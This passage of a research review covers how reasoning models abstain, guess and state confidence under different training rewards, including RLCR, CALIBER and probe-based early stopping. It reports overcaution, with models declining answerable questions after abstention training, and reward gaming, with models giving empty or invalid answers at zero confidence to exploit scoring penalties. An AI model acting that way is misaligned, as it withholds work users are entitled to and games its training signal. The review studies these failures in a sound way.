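*AA-Omniscience* (2025) introduced a test of factual knowledge with an index that penalizes wrong answers more than abstentions. The testing firm Artificial Analysis publishes scores for newer models at several effort settings in *All evaluations*. GPT-6 Astra scores 44 on the index at high effort and 43 at extra-high effort. Claude Fable 5.1 answers 67% of questions correctly at maximum effort and 66% at extra-high effort.

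At these settings, extra reasoning does little for factual recall, much as the earlier budget experiments found. The index scores combine right answers, wrong answers and abstentions, so they can't show whether extra reasoning affects abstention. If GPT-6 Astra recalled slightly more at extra-high effort but also guessed slightly more often, its score could barely change. Comparing only the top settings also leaves out the step from no reasoning to some reasoning, where the Minecraft study found its largest effects.

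MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model that does not reason, has the lowest "hallucination rate" on the same test, at 1%. A model of that size can answer few of the questions correctly, so it presumably declines almost all of them. A low rate of false answers can therefore come from declining questions indiscriminately.

Reasoning models can also differ greatly in how often they abstain. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* compares two of the company's small reasoning models on SimpleQA.

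| Model | Declined | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 1% | 24% | 75% |
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 52% | 22% | 26% |

o4-mini and gpt-5-thinking-mini answer about the same number of questions correctly, but o4-mini guesses on nearly all the others. If a right answer scores 1, a wrong answer −1 and an abstention 0, o4-mini averages −0.51 per question and gpt-5-thinking-mini averages −0.04. Their abstention rates differ by 51 percentage points, which is more than the effect of turning thinking on or off in any of the 13 models in the Minecraft study. Both models reason before answering, so the difference probably comes from how OpenAI trained them.

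## Training experiments that lower or restore abstention

The gap between o4-mini and gpt-5-thinking-mini suggests that training can make a reasoning model more likely to guess or more likely to decline. Researchers have tested this by changing the rewards and the mixture of questions in reinforcement learning. Others have tried to restore abstention without retraining, by interrupting the chain of thought. Most of these remedies make models abstain more on unanswerable questions, but some also make them decline questions they could answer.

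### Why guessing pays

The scoring rule in Wang and colleagues' experiment gives 1 point for a correct answer, 0 for abstaining and $-k$ for a wrong answer. Answering therefore has a higher expected score than abstaining only when the chance of being right exceeds $k/(1+k)$, which is 50% for a penalty of 1 and 75% for a penalty of 3. In basic RLVR $k$ is 0, so a guess never scores lower than abstaining.

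The same arithmetic applies to training. Suppose a model produces ten rollouts for a hard problem, of which six are "I don't know", three are wrong and one is right. The last three columns show how far each kind of rollout scores above or below the group's average. Training encourages the kinds that score above average.

| Penalty $k$ | Group average | Right answer | Wrong answer | "I don't know" |
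|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1 | +0.9 | −0.1 | −0.1 |
| 1 | −0.2 | +1.2 | −0.8 | +0.2 |
| 3 | −0.8 | +1.8 | −2.2 | +0.8 |

Training discourages "I don't know" exactly as much as a wrong answer when there is no penalty for wrong answers. A penalty of 1 or 3 makes training encourage "I don't know", because this model's guesses are right only a quarter of the time.

In OpenAI's *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai and colleagues make the general argument and apply it to benchmarks as well. They prove that under right-or-wrong grading, abstaining is never the best response, whatever the model believes about the answer. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they reviewed grade this way. They propose that tests state a confidence threshold $t$ in the instructions and deduct $t/(1-t)$ points for a mistake, or 9 points at a threshold of 90%. (For 75% the paper prints a penalty of 2, but its formula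 gives 3.) Wang and colleagues found that models barely react to penalties stated in a prompt, so models would probably need training on such scoring before it changed their behavior.

This argument concerns questions that have answers. Ordinary mathematics training contains no deliberately unanswerable problems, so it neither rewards nor punishes a model for how it handles them. Experiments are needed to show whether a habit of guessing on answerable questions carries over to unanswerable ones.

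### Refusals before and after reinforcement learning

Song, Shi and Zhao (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, measured how often four open models refused unanswerable questions before and after reinforcement learning. The models were Qwen2.5-7B, its instruction-tuned version, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B. The researchers trained them on about 40,000 competition problems from the DeepScaleR collection, using proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. Each question came with an instruction to reply "I don't know" if the model didn't know the answer.

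OpenAI's o3-mini edited problems from the same collection to make them unanswerable while still looking ordinary. It could delete a key fact, make one vague, add an impossible condition, ask about something the problem never mentions, or remove the question itself. In one original problem, someone writes consecutive whole numbers beginning with 1 on a blackboard and erases one, and the rest average 35 7/17. The numbers must run from 1 to 69, and the erased number is 7. Without the words "beginning with 1", they could also run from 27 to 44, with 37 erased. Given that version, a model trained in the ordinary way assumed there were 18 numbers and answered 37.

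Two of the researchers checked a sample and judged 87% of o3-mini's edits successful, though they agreed only moderately. Roughly one in eight of the "unanswerable" problems may therefore be faulty, and some may still have an answer.

After ordinary training, every model refused less often on all three test sets of unanswerable questions. On UMWP, a set of word problems written by people, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's refusal rate dropped from 30% to 8%, a relative fall of 73%. The abstract reports relative falls of more than 80%. In 11 of the 12 combinations of model and test set, the trained model refused less than 10% of the time.

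These models seldom refused even before training, so a large relative fall can be small in percentage points. The researchers also counted a refusal only if the final answer was exactly "I don't know", so a model that pointed out the missing number in other words was not counted as refusing. Still, comparing a model with itself before and after training gives better evidence about reinforcement learning than comparing separately trained models. The fall for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct is also far larger than the 1 or 2 points in Tülu 3.

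### Making a tenth of the problems unanswerable

Song and colleagues then replaced 10% of the training problems with unanswerable ones. The model earned 1 point for correctly answering an answerable problem or for saying "I don't know" to an unanswerable one, and 0 otherwise. The table compares this mixture with ordinary training. SelfAware contains unanswerable factual questions, such as where all aliens are located, and AMC23 contains 40 competition problems.

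| Model | Refusals, UMWP | Refusals, SelfAware | Accuracy, GSM8K | Accuracy, AMC23 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1% → 81% | 1% → 94% | 90% → 88% | 55% → 47% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 8% → 85% | 9% → 99% | 90% → 85% | 57% → 50% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0% → 79% | 1% → 70% | 83% → 79% | 15% → 12% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0% → 4% | 16% → 35% | 80% → 80% | 57% → 47% |

The three larger models learned to refuse far more often than they had before any training. The smallest hardly changed on mathematics until 30% of its training problems were unanswerable. Larger shares of unanswerable problems lowered accuracy on answerable tests. With half the problems unanswerable, Qwen2.5-7B's average fell from about 55% to 45%, and Llama's from 36% to 25%.

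The reward helps explain this cost. Let $u$ be the chance that a problem is unanswerable, judging by what the model can tell, and $q$ the chance that the model would solve it if it does have an answer. Refusing earns $u$ on average and answering earns $(1-u)q$, so refusing pays when

$$u > (1-u)\,q.$$

For a model that can't tell answerable problems from unanswerable ones, $u$ is the share of unanswerable problems in training. When that share is 10%, refusing has a higher expected reward than answering only on problems the model would solve less than 11% of the time. At 50%, refusing has the higher expected reward on every problem the model isn't certain to solve. Training with a large share of unanswerable problems therefore rewards blanket refusal until the model learns to recognize which problems are unanswerable.

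The paper reports accuracy on answerable problems but not how often the models wrongly refused them. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct solved 85% of the GSM8K problems, so it refused at most 15% of them. The researchers tested no answerable factual questions, so the results put no upper limit on wrong refusals of those. The 99% refusal rate on SelfAware could mean that the model learned to recognize the boundaries of its knowledge, as the researchers interpret it, or that it learned to refuse almost anything other than mathematics.

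### Rewarding an early stop

Tsvilodub, Höth and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models*, found that reasoning models often mention missing information early and then keep going. In their tests, models needed at most about the first quarter of a chain of thought to identify the gap. The researchers designed a reward for stopping there. For a chain of $n$ sentences in which sentence $k$ is the first to note missing information, the reward is

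$$r = 0.5 + 0.5\,a - 0.5\,\frac{n-k}{n},$$

where $a$ is 1 for a correct answer or an appropriate abstention, and 0 otherwise. Another language model reads the chain to find sentence $k$. If it finds none, the last term is zero. Suppose a model notices a missing number in sentence 10 and eventually abstains. If it writes 40 sentences, it earns 0.625, but if it stops after 12, it earns about 0.92.

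One study trained three models with about 4 billion parameters and one with 8 billion. About 60% of the training questions were unanswerable. Each prompt warned that information might be missing and told the model to stop and abstain if so. Abstention recall rose by an average of 17.5 points according to the paper's main text, or 14.7% according to its abstract. Accuracy on answerable questions fell by 3 points, and chains of thought became 44% shorter.

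The researchers also trained the models with two simpler rewards. One scored only accuracy, counting appropriate abstentions as correct, and the other subtracted a length penalty. The table gives recall and accuracy for the three smaller models on AbstentionBench, excluding subjective and false-premise questions. The lengths are averages for all four models over the study's two test sets.

| Reward | Abstention recall | Accuracy on answerable questions | Tokens on unanswerable questions |
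|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.69 | 0.72 | 1,261 |
| Accuracy only | 0.85 | 0.69 | 1,170 |
| Accuracy and length | 0.84 | 0.64 | 243 |
| Accuracy and early stopping | 0.77 | 0.72 | 591 |

The accuracy-only reward raised abstention twice as much as the early-stopping reward, so most of the improvement seems to come from training on unanswerable questions and rewarding models for declining them, which all three methods do. The early-stopping term shortened the reasoning and, on these questions, preserved more correct answers. Across both test sets, though, the accuracy-only reward lowered answer accuracy by 2 points, compared with 3 for the early-stopping reward.

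In a separate check on 1,000 questions, the Qwen3-4B model trained with the early-stopping reward declined 18.4% of the answerable ones. The paper doesn't give the rate before training, so the increase is unknown. The appendix shows that this model's accuracy on answerable GSM8K questions fell from 95.4% after 20 training steps to 76.2% after 200, while its abstention recall fell from 0.77 to 0.73. The other two small models lost about 20 points of accuracy between their early and final versions. The paper doesn't explain these drops. Excess abstention is a plausible cause, since a model that couldn't recognize unanswerable questions would get the most reward from this training mixture by declining everything.

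### How long people take

The idea for the early-stopping reward came partly from an experiment with people. Tsvilodub and colleagues recruited 126 participants online and analyzed the 83 who passed an attention check. Each participant saw examples of answerable and unanswerable questions, then worked through six more. For each one, they pressed a button to say whether the question had a definite answer, then typed either the answer or an explanation of what was missing.

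People spent about as long on unanswerable questions as on answerable ones. The estimated difference was about 3%, but the uncertainty range extended to roughly 20%. Times for the button press alone showed the same pattern. Before training, the four models wrote about 20% more tokens on unanswerable questions than on answerable ones.

The researchers call the human pattern efficient, but equal times don't show that people stop as soon as they notice a gap. Someone who did so should often finish sooner than someone who solves the whole problem. The instructions also told participants that some questions had no definite answer, which gave them a reason to look for gaps. The experiment is a useful benchmark for the models' accuracy and length, but weak evidence about how people decide to abstain.

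### Noticing a flaw and answering anyway

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly*, studied what models do after noticing that something is wrong with a question. They gave five reasoning models with 7 to 14 billion parameters unanswerable problems from Song and colleagues' dataset and told them to reply "I don't know" if information was missing. When the models didn't abstain, they were often still reasoning at the limit of 10,000 tokens. On the test set, R1-Distill-Llama-8B abstained on 17% of the problems, gave a definite answer to 28%, and reached the limit on the other 55%.

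The researchers interrupted the failed chains at points such as the word "wait" and asked for an immediate answer. In more than half of the unfinished cases, the model replied "I don't know" at one or more of these points. When asked why the problem was unanswerable, the models often gave the correct reason. The researchers also trained probes on chain-of-thought activations to separate answerable from unanswerable problems. By the end of the reasoning, most probes were over 80% accurate.

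Each test has a weakness. A model interrupted many times has many chances to say "I don't know", and the researchers don't report how often it did so on answerable problems. Asking why a problem is unanswerable tells the model that it is unanswerable. The probes were trained and tested on problems from the same dataset, so they may have learned to detect signs of o3-mini's editing. Together, the tests are good evidence that the relevant information is often available during reasoning, much as s1.1 wrote that the ladder's length was missing before it chose an option. They are less convincing evidence that the model has reached a conclusion and then ignored it.

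Liu and colleagues used the probes to build a remedy that needs no retraining of the model:

1. At the end of each segment of reasoning, the probe estimates the chance that the problem is unanswerable.
2. If the estimate passes a threshold, the system inserts an instruction saying that information may be missing, forbidding unstated assumptions and telling the model to reply "I don't know" if its reasoning depends on any.
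3. The system then ends the reasoning early and has the model respond.

| Model | Abstention on unanswerable problems | Accuracy on answerable problems |
|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 16.9% → 60.9% | 62.0% → 60.9% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 21.1% → 73.9% | 69.7% → 67.3% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 37.0% → 74.3% | 70.4% → 68.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 47.2% → 75.3% | 60.9% → 61.6% |
| Qwen3-14B | 54.2% → 78.2% | 66.6% → 65.0% |

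The instruction mattered more than the early exit. R1-Distill-Llama-8B abstained on 43% of the unanswerable problems with the instruction alone, but on only 26% with the early exit alone, where its share of definite answers rose from 28% to 33%. When its reasoning is cut short, the model seems to invent the missing detail unless it is told that it may decline to answer.

### False alarms on new questions

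The loss of accuracy was small in these tests but may be larger on other questions. In *Statistical Early Stopping for Reasoning Models*, Xie, Wang and colleagues (2026) retested the probes on two 14-billion-parameter models, using a threshold set on GSM8K problems to keep false alarms rare. On two sets of mathematics problems less similar to GSM8K, the probe wrongly flagged 31% of the answerable problems for the DeepSeek model and about 40% for Qwen3-14B. The retest counted every flag as a stop, but in the original method the model can still answer after reading the inserted instruction.

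Tsvilodub and colleagues tested the method, including its instruction, on Qwen3-4B. With it, the model declined to answer 33.3% of answerable questions, compared with 18.4% for the model they had trained themselves. It abstained on 79.2% of unanswerable questions, no better than the 79.4% for the unmodified model, which was already prompted to stop and abstain if information was missing.

Xie and colleagues instead monitor the wording of the reasoning. They compiled 102 phrases, such as "impossible to determine", that were typical of chains of thought on unanswerable problems. Such phrases also appear when models reason about problems they can solve, so the method stops the reasoning only when they become unusually frequent. One of its two rules checks their density every 250 tokens against a limit, which is based on the highest density in each of $n$ chains on answerable problems. With 99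 such chains and a permitted false-alarm rate of 5%, the limit is the 95th-lowest of these maximums. The highest density in a new chain on a similar problem is equally likely to take any of the 100 ranks, so it exceeds the limit at most 5% of the time.

Averaged over 12 models, the two rules stopped reasoning on 47% to 75% of unanswerable problems and about 1% to 5.5% of answerable ones, depending on the test set. False alarms were rare even on the two sets where the probes had performed poorly. The rules miss many short chains, which can end before the first check at 250 tokens. They also determine only when reasoning stops, so the developer has to choose whether the system then abstains, asks the user for the missing detail or does something else.

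### What excess abstention costs

Thakur and colleagues tested three models on their Minecraft questions, with retrieved passages. All three had been fine-tuned for abstention. Trust-Align 3B and 7B were trained on pairs of preferred and rejected responses so that they would answer only from retrieved documents and otherwise abstain. Abstain-R1 3B was trained through reinforcement learning to say "I don't know" and explain what is missing. The table compares them with the Qwen2.5 models they were fine-tuned from. The attempt rates for the two Qwen2.5 models are calculated from their published accuracies.

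| Model | Correct abstention | Answerable questions attempted | Accuracy on all answerable questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 35.7% | about 98% | 49.1% |
| Trust-Align 3B | 89.3% | 43.6% | 22.7% |
| Abstain-R1 3B | 87.7% | 73.1% | 44.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 57.0% | about 96% | 57.9% |
| Trust-Align 7B | 89.7% | 42.7% | 24.5% |

Trust-Align 7B was one of the best models in the study on unanswerable questions, but it also declined 401 of the 700 answerable questions, and the model it started from averaged 52.4% accuracy on those. It was no more accurate than that model on the questions it attempted (57.4% compared with 60.5%), so it wasn't withholding the answers most likely to be wrong. Its rule against using outside knowledge explains only a little of this. The search returned the source passage for 91% of answerable questions, so Trust-Align 7B must have had that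 passage and still declined to answer for at least 48% of all answerable questions.

Whether the trade is worthwhile depends on the penalty for mistakes. Over the whole benchmark, the original 7B model gives about 41 right and 39 wrong answers per 100 questions, and Trust-Align 7B gives about 17 right and 16 wrong. These figures count any response to an unanswerable question as wrong unless it is an abstention. With no penalty, the original model scores much higher. With a penalty of 1 point per wrong answer, the two score about the same. With a penalty of 3, Trust-Align scores −30 and the original model −78, but a system that never answered would beat both with a score of 0.

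Thakur and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning moves models along the existing trade-off between abstaining and answering without improving that trade-off. They caution that neither method was designed for this setting, where models may also use their own knowledge. Abstain-R1 did better than the Trust-Align models, though most of its gain came from its prompt. Given the same prompt, the untrained 3B model reached 75.7% correct abstention while attempting 75.9% of answerable questions. Training then raised correct abstention by 12 points and lowered attempts by about 3 points.

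## Training models to state confidence before and after reasoning

Training a model to abstain fixes one confidence threshold for answering, although the right threshold depends on how serious a mistake would be. Researchers have also trained models to state accurate confidence, which lets each user choose a threshold later. Most of these methods train a model to give one estimate, either before reasoning or after the answer, but CALIBER trains it to give both.

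### A reward for honest confidence

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, introduced reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR). It adds a Brier penalty to the usual reward for a right answer. If $c$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and $q$ is the stated confidence, the reward is

$$R = c - (q-c)^2.$$

A right answer at 0.9 confidence earns 0.99, and a wrong one at 0.9 loses 0.81. If the answer has a chance $p$ of being right, the expected reward is

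$$\mathbb{E}[R] = p - p(1-q)^2 - (1-p)q^2 = p^2 - (q-p)^2.$$

The last term is zero when the model states its true chance of being right, $q = p$, which leaves an expected reward of $p^2$. Stating this true chance therefore maximizes the expected reward for any given answer, and when the model does so, the answer most likely to be right has the highest expected reward.

The Brier penalty alone lacks this second property. With honest confidence, its expected value is $-p(1-p)$, which is highest when the model is certain that its answer is right or certain that it is wrong.

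| Answer, with honest confidence | Brier penalty alone | RLCR |
|---|---|---|
| Certain to be wrong | 0 | 0 |
| 30% chance of being right | −0.21 | 0.09 |
| 70% chance of being right | −0.21 | 0.49 |

Damani and colleagues tested the penalty alone on a model that ordinary RLVR had already made accurate. The model learned to give empty or trivial answers with zero confidence, and its accuracy fell to 0%. Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) reported a similar failure in *Confidence Before Answering*, with confidence stated before reasoning. When they followed accuracy training with a stage that rewarded only confidence, the model began refusing easy problems. When asked for the $x$ that makes the vectors (2, 1) and (x, −1) parallel, it output a confidence of 0.003 and a request for more context.

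Some scoring rules cannot replace the Brier penalty. A logarithmic penalty also rewards honest confidence, but it has no upper limit. By a similar calculation, a deliberately wrong answer given with zero confidence scores better on average than an honest attempt with less than about a 65% chance of success. In a toy task of predicting random draws, a model trained with the logarithmic penalty almost always gave an invalid answer with zero confidence, while one trained with the Brier penalty reached 34% accuracy. The logarithmic penalty did not cause this behavior on real questions.

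RLCR also changes how much reward the model gains by becoming more accurate. Raising the chance of success from 10% to 20% adds 0.03 to the expected reward, while raising it from 80% to 90% adds 0.17. Under the ordinary reward, both add 0.10. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (Ma, Wen and colleagues, 2026) compared RLCR with ordinary RLVR on five mathematics tests. RLCR was less accurate on the two hardest, by 7 points on AIME 2024 and 4 on AIME 2025, but slightly more accurate on the other three. The smaller gain in reward at low success rates could explain this pattern, but each AIME test has only 30 problems, so chance could also account for some of the difference.

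### What RLCR achieved

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, a test where each answer requires facts from two paragraphs. To create uncertainty, they removed one or both of those paragraphs from two-thirds of the questions. The model reasoned, answered, analyzed what might be wrong, and then stated its confidence.

| Training | HotpotQA accuracy | ECE | AUROC | Accuracy on six other tests | ECE | AUROC |
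|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 53.3% | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| RLVR | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| RLVR plus a separate classifier | 63.0% | 0.07 | 0.66 | 53.9% | 0.24 | 0.58 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.68 |

RLCR kept nearly all the accuracy of RLVR and greatly improved calibration. But the RLVR model is a weak baseline because it never had to state its confidence during training. The classifier, a second 7-billion-parameter model trained to judge the first model's answers, is a stronger one. When the researchers trained on mathematics instead, the classifier matched RLCR's ECE of 0.10 on mathematics tests and had a better AUROC (0.78 against 0.67). RLCR still did better on unfamiliar subjects.

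Damani and colleagues suggest that this may be because RLCR's confidence has to keep up with the model's changing abilities. *Shared Experience, Separate Learning* (2026) supports this idea with a small confidence predictor that learns from a model's rollouts while the model is still training. In seven of eight comparisons with equal amounts of data, it had lower ECE and higher AUROC than the same predictor trained afterward on the finished model's answers.

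The written analysis of uncertainty affected calibration much less than the reward did. Without the analysis, the RLCR model's ECE on HotpotQA rose from 0.03 to 0.09, while its responses shrank from 249 tokens to 113. Asking the RLVR model for the same analysis lowered its ECE only from 0.37 to 0.34. This agrees with the editing experiment on R1-Distill, in which removing the model's assessment of its own confidence had little effect.

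Ordinary RLVR raised the ECE of stated confidence in all eight combinations of two models and four datasets that Finlay and colleagues tested. The increase was sharpest on GPQA, where the 7B model's ECE went from 0.42 to 0.61 even though its accuracy rose by 3 points. In Ma and colleagues' tests of Qwen3-8B, RLVR made the model's token probabilities more overconfident, but the ECE of its stated confidence fell from 0.435 to 0.372 as accuracy rose. The AUROC of stated confidence also fell, from 0.61 to 0.53, which higher accuracy can't explain.

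### Five methods on one problem

Suppose a model attempts a mathematics problem eight times during training and gets five right, a success rate of 0.625. RLCR trains the confidence in each attempt toward 1 if that attempt was right and toward 0 if it was wrong. Other methods also use the success rate across all eight attempts.

In CoCA, a method by Li and colleagues, the model states its confidence before it reasons. The model has not yet attempted an answer at that point, so the target for its confidence is 0.625 every time.

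*Confidence-Calibrated Small-Large Language Model Collaboration for Cost-Efficient Reasoning* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) presents COREA, which has the model state its confidence after answering. But the target is still the share of the group's answers that are correct, so the five right answers and three wrong ones should all receive 0.625.

DCPO, a method from Ma and colleagues, also has the model state its confidence after the answer, and trains that confidence toward a weighted average of the two targets. With equal weights, the target is halfway between 0.625 and 1 for a right answer and halfway between 0.625 and 0 for a wrong one.

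| Method | When the model states confidence | Target if right | Target if wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLCR | After answering | 1 | 0 |
| CoCA | Before reasoning | 0.625 | 0.625 |
| COREA | After answering | 0.625 | 0.625 |
| DCPO, equal weights | After answering | 0.81 | 0.31 |
| CALIBER, early estimate | Before reasoning | 0.625 | 0.625 |
| CALIBER, final estimate | After answering | 1 | 0 |

Mixing in the group's success rate makes the target less noisy, since one lucky attempt can't move it from 0 to 1. But a group target teaches the model to ignore evidence in the particular answer. In Ma and colleagues' tests on mathematics, DCPO had an average ECE of 0.128, compared with 0.209 for the group target alone and 0.138 for the single-answer target alone.

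CoCA and DCPO also separate the rewards within each response, so that the reward for confidence affects only the tokens that state it and the reward for correctness affects only the reasoning and answer. Ma and colleagues argue that the two goals otherwise conflict in an overconfident model. The model tends to state higher confidence when it is right, so making right answers more common raises its average confidence further.

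However, their derivation holds the success rate fixed. If accuracy rises by 10 points, the shift in the mix of right and wrong answers raises average confidence by at most 10 points, so that shift can't widen the gap between confidence and accuracy.

The experiments partly support the argument. Without separate rewards, DCPO's ECE doubled to 0.258 and its accuracy fell from 60.8% to 57.3%. Li and colleagues saw no such loss of accuracy when they trained CoCA without separate rewards. Their model's AUROC also stayed the same on mathematics, the subject it was trained on, but fell from 0.74 to 0.52 on programming.

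### How CALIBER trains two estimates

Finlay and colleagues, at the AI company Cohere, combined the targets of CoCA and RLCR in one response. The model writes four labeled parts in order: an early estimate of its chance of success, its reasoning, its answer, and a final estimate of whether that answer is right. Training has three stages:

1. The model learns to produce the four parts in the correct format.
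2. In a warmup stage, it earns rewards only for a good early estimate and the correct format.
3. It then also earns rewards for right answers and good final estimates.

In the last stage, a correctly formatted rollout $i$ earns

$$R_i = 1 + c_i + \bigl[1-(p_{\text{early},i}-\hat p)^2\bigr] + \bigl[1-(p_{\text{final},i}-c_i)^2\bigr],$$

where the first 1 is for the format and $\hat p$ is the group's success rate. Four of the eight attempts at the problem above might earn these rewards:

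| Early estimate | Answer | Final estimate | Reward for early estimate | Reward for answer | Reward for final estimate | Total with format |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | Right | 0.9 | 0.999 | 1 | 0.99 | 3.99 |
| 0.9 | Right | 0.9 | 0.924 | 1 | 0.99 | 3.91 |
| 0.6 | Wrong | 0.3 | 0.999 | 0 | 0.91 | 2.91 |
| 0.6 | Wrong | 0.9 | 0.999 | 0 | 0.19 | 2.19 |

An early estimate of 0.6 earns the same reward whether the attempt succeeds or fails. The final estimate earns more when the model adjusts it based on the attempt, as in the third row, where the model lowers its confidence in a wrong answer.

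The table also shows why the warmup is needed. If all eight attempts begin with an estimate of 0.9, each earns 0.924 for it. This reward cancels out when training subtracts the group's average, so nothing pushes the model toward 0.625. If the early estimates range from 0.85 to 0.95, their rewards differ by at most 0.055, while a right answer earns a full point more than a wrong one. Which attempts happen to be right then affects the rewards much more than the early estimates do.

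When Finlay and colleagues used all the rewards from the start, the early estimates collapsed to a few values and never recovered. The warmup gives the estimates time to spread out. This warmup took 400 of the 500 training steps for a 7-billion-parameter model and 100 for a 30-billion-parameter model. CoCA addresses the same problem with separate rewards, which compare the confidence statements only with one another.

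### Results on familiar and unfamiliar questions

Finlay and colleagues trained each method on about 30,000 mathematics problems with numerical answers and tested it on 1,000 others. To compare only the timing of the estimate and its target, they removed other features of the earlier methods, including the separate rewards. They added "-lite" to the names of three simplified versions. For CALIBER, the results below cover only the final estimate.

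| Method | 7B ECE | 7B AUROC | 30B ECE | 30B AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLVR | 0.211 | 0.502 | 0.162 | 0.528 |
| RLCR | 0.092 | 0.753 | 0.029 | 0.807 |
| COREA-lite | 0.079 | 0.793 | 0.039 | 0.787 |
| CoCA-lite | 0.070 | 0.681 | 0.023 | 0.508 |
| DCPO-lite | 0.059 | 0.780 | 0.027 | 0.811 |
| CALIBER | 0.028 | 0.806 | 0.022 | 0.797 |

At 7B, CALIBER's ECE was less than half that of DCPO-lite, the best method with a single estimate. CALIBER's accuracy was 0.9 points lower than RLVR's at 7B and 1.6 points lower at 30B. At 30B, its advantage in ECE over most other methods was negligible, particularly since the researchers used the same 1,000 problems both to choose which checkpoint to report and to evaluate it.

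CoCA-lite's ECE at 30B looks just as good, but its AUROC is close to 0.5 because it is the model described earlier whose confidence is nearly constant. This is not a fair test of the original CoCA, because the original uses separate rewards, and its AUROC on programming fell almost as low when Li and colleagues removed them. COREA-lite also differs from the original COREA, because it uses squared error instead of absolute error. Zhang and colleagues found that squared error raised their method's ECE from 0.12 to 0.31, which they attribute to unstable training.

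COREA-lite's training target assigns the same confidence to right and wrong answers to the same question, so the method mostly teaches the model to recognize hard questions. It still achieved a high AUROC, close to CALIBER's overall and slightly better on TriviaQA at both model sizes. This suggests that much of the AUROC in these results comes from recognizing hard questions rather than spotting failed attempts.

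The researchers then tested the models on three sets of questions unlike the training problems. The table shows the models' ECE. "Swapped" is CALIBER with its two targets exchanged.

| Model and test | Best single-estimate method | RLCR | Swapped | CALIBER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, mathematics | 0.059 | 0.092 | 0.024 | 0.028 |
| 7B, GPQA | 0.127 | 0.149 | 0.123 | 0.093 |
| 7B, TriviaQA | 0.121 | 0.161 | 0.128 | 0.082 |
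| 7B, SimpleQA | 0.464 | 0.546 | 0.529 | 0.296 |
| 30B, mathematics | 0.023 | 0.029 | 0.087 | 0.022 |
| 30B, GPQA | 0.090 | 0.130 | 0.143 | 0.025 |
| 30B, TriviaQA | 0.119 | 0.144 | 0.256 | 0.111 |
| 30B, SimpleQA | 0.374 | 0.437 | 0.536 | 0.399 |

CALIBER had the lowest ECE on five of the six unfamiliar tests, but ECE alone can make it look better than it is. The 7B model's Brier score on GPQA was 0.246, slightly worse than the 0.236 it would have scored by always stating its average accuracy of 38%. On SimpleQA, where both models got only about 5% right, every method remained badly overconfident.

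RLCR is the closest comparison for judging whether an early estimate improves the final one, because it trains the final estimate on the same target. CALIBER had lower ECE than RLCR in all eight rows, but the warmup is another difference between the methods. RLCR's accuracy on GPQA at 30B was also unusually low (43%, against CALIBER's 58%), which accounts for some of the ECE gap there.

### Swapping the targets

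In the swapped version, the early estimate learned from the correctness of the single attempt and the final estimate learned from the group's success rate. This should do more harm to the final estimate. For the problem with five correct attempts out of eight, the average squared error of an early estimate $q$ against single results is

$$\tfrac{5}{8}(1-q)^2 + \tfrac{3}{8}q^2 = (q-0.625)^2 + 0.234,$$

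so the best early estimate is still 0.625, and the single results only make training noisier. A group target for the final estimate, by contrast, tells the model to disregard the answer it has just written.

Swapping the targets raised ECE on all the unfamiliar tests. On mathematics, it slightly lowered the 7B model's ECE, from 0.028 to 0.024, but also lowered its AUROC. This fits the theory, because an accurate estimate of a question's success rate is perfectly calibrated even if it ignores the answer. A model may learn those rates well on familiar problems, but its estimates of difficulty are less reliable on unfamiliar ones, so evidence from the attempt should matter more there.

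The 7B results are better evidence about the targets than the 30B results. The swapped runs had 400 steps of preparation and 100 of full training, the same schedule CALIBER used at 7B. At 30B, CALIBER had 100 steps of preparation and 400 of full training, so the schedule could explain part of the large differences there.

### How confidence moves during a response

Finlay and colleagues report CALIBER's early estimates only in an appendix, averaged separately for right and wrong answers. The overall averages below are calculated from those figures and the models' accuracy. The last two columns show average confidence on right answers minus average confidence on wrong ones.

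| Model and test | Accuracy | Early average | Final average | Early difference | Final difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, mathematics | 78% | 75% | 77% | 16 points | 29 points |
| 7B, GPQA | 38% | 52% | 43% | 2 | 6 |
| 7B, TriviaQA | 63% | 59% | 71% | 13 | 27 |
| 7B, SimpleQA | 5% | 37% | 35% | 6 | 13 |
| 30B, mathematics | 82% | 93% | 83% | 2 | 22 |
| 30B, GPQA | 58% | 89% | 59% | 0 | 14 |
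| 30B, TriviaQA | 57% | 89% | 68% | 1 | 27 |
| 30B, SimpleQA | 5% | 88% | 45% | 0 | 9 |

The difference in confidence between right and wrong answers grew in every row, as the information argument predicts, but average confidence did not always move closer to accuracy. On TriviaQA, the 7B model's average confidence went from 4 points below its accuracy to 8 points above it.

In one response, the 7B model had to count the ways to join 20 points on a circle with 10 chords that don't cross. Its early estimate was 30%. While reasoning, it recognized a standard counting problem, calculated the correct answer of 16,796, and raised its confidence to 70%. In another, one person has flu and 196 people are infected after two rounds, and the question asks how many people each person infects per round. The model began at 80%, but its equation, $1 + x + x^2 = 196$, had no whole-number solution. It answered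 14 anyway and lowered its confidence to 30%. (The original patient also infects people in the second round, so the equation should be $(1+x)^2 = 196$, which gives 13.)

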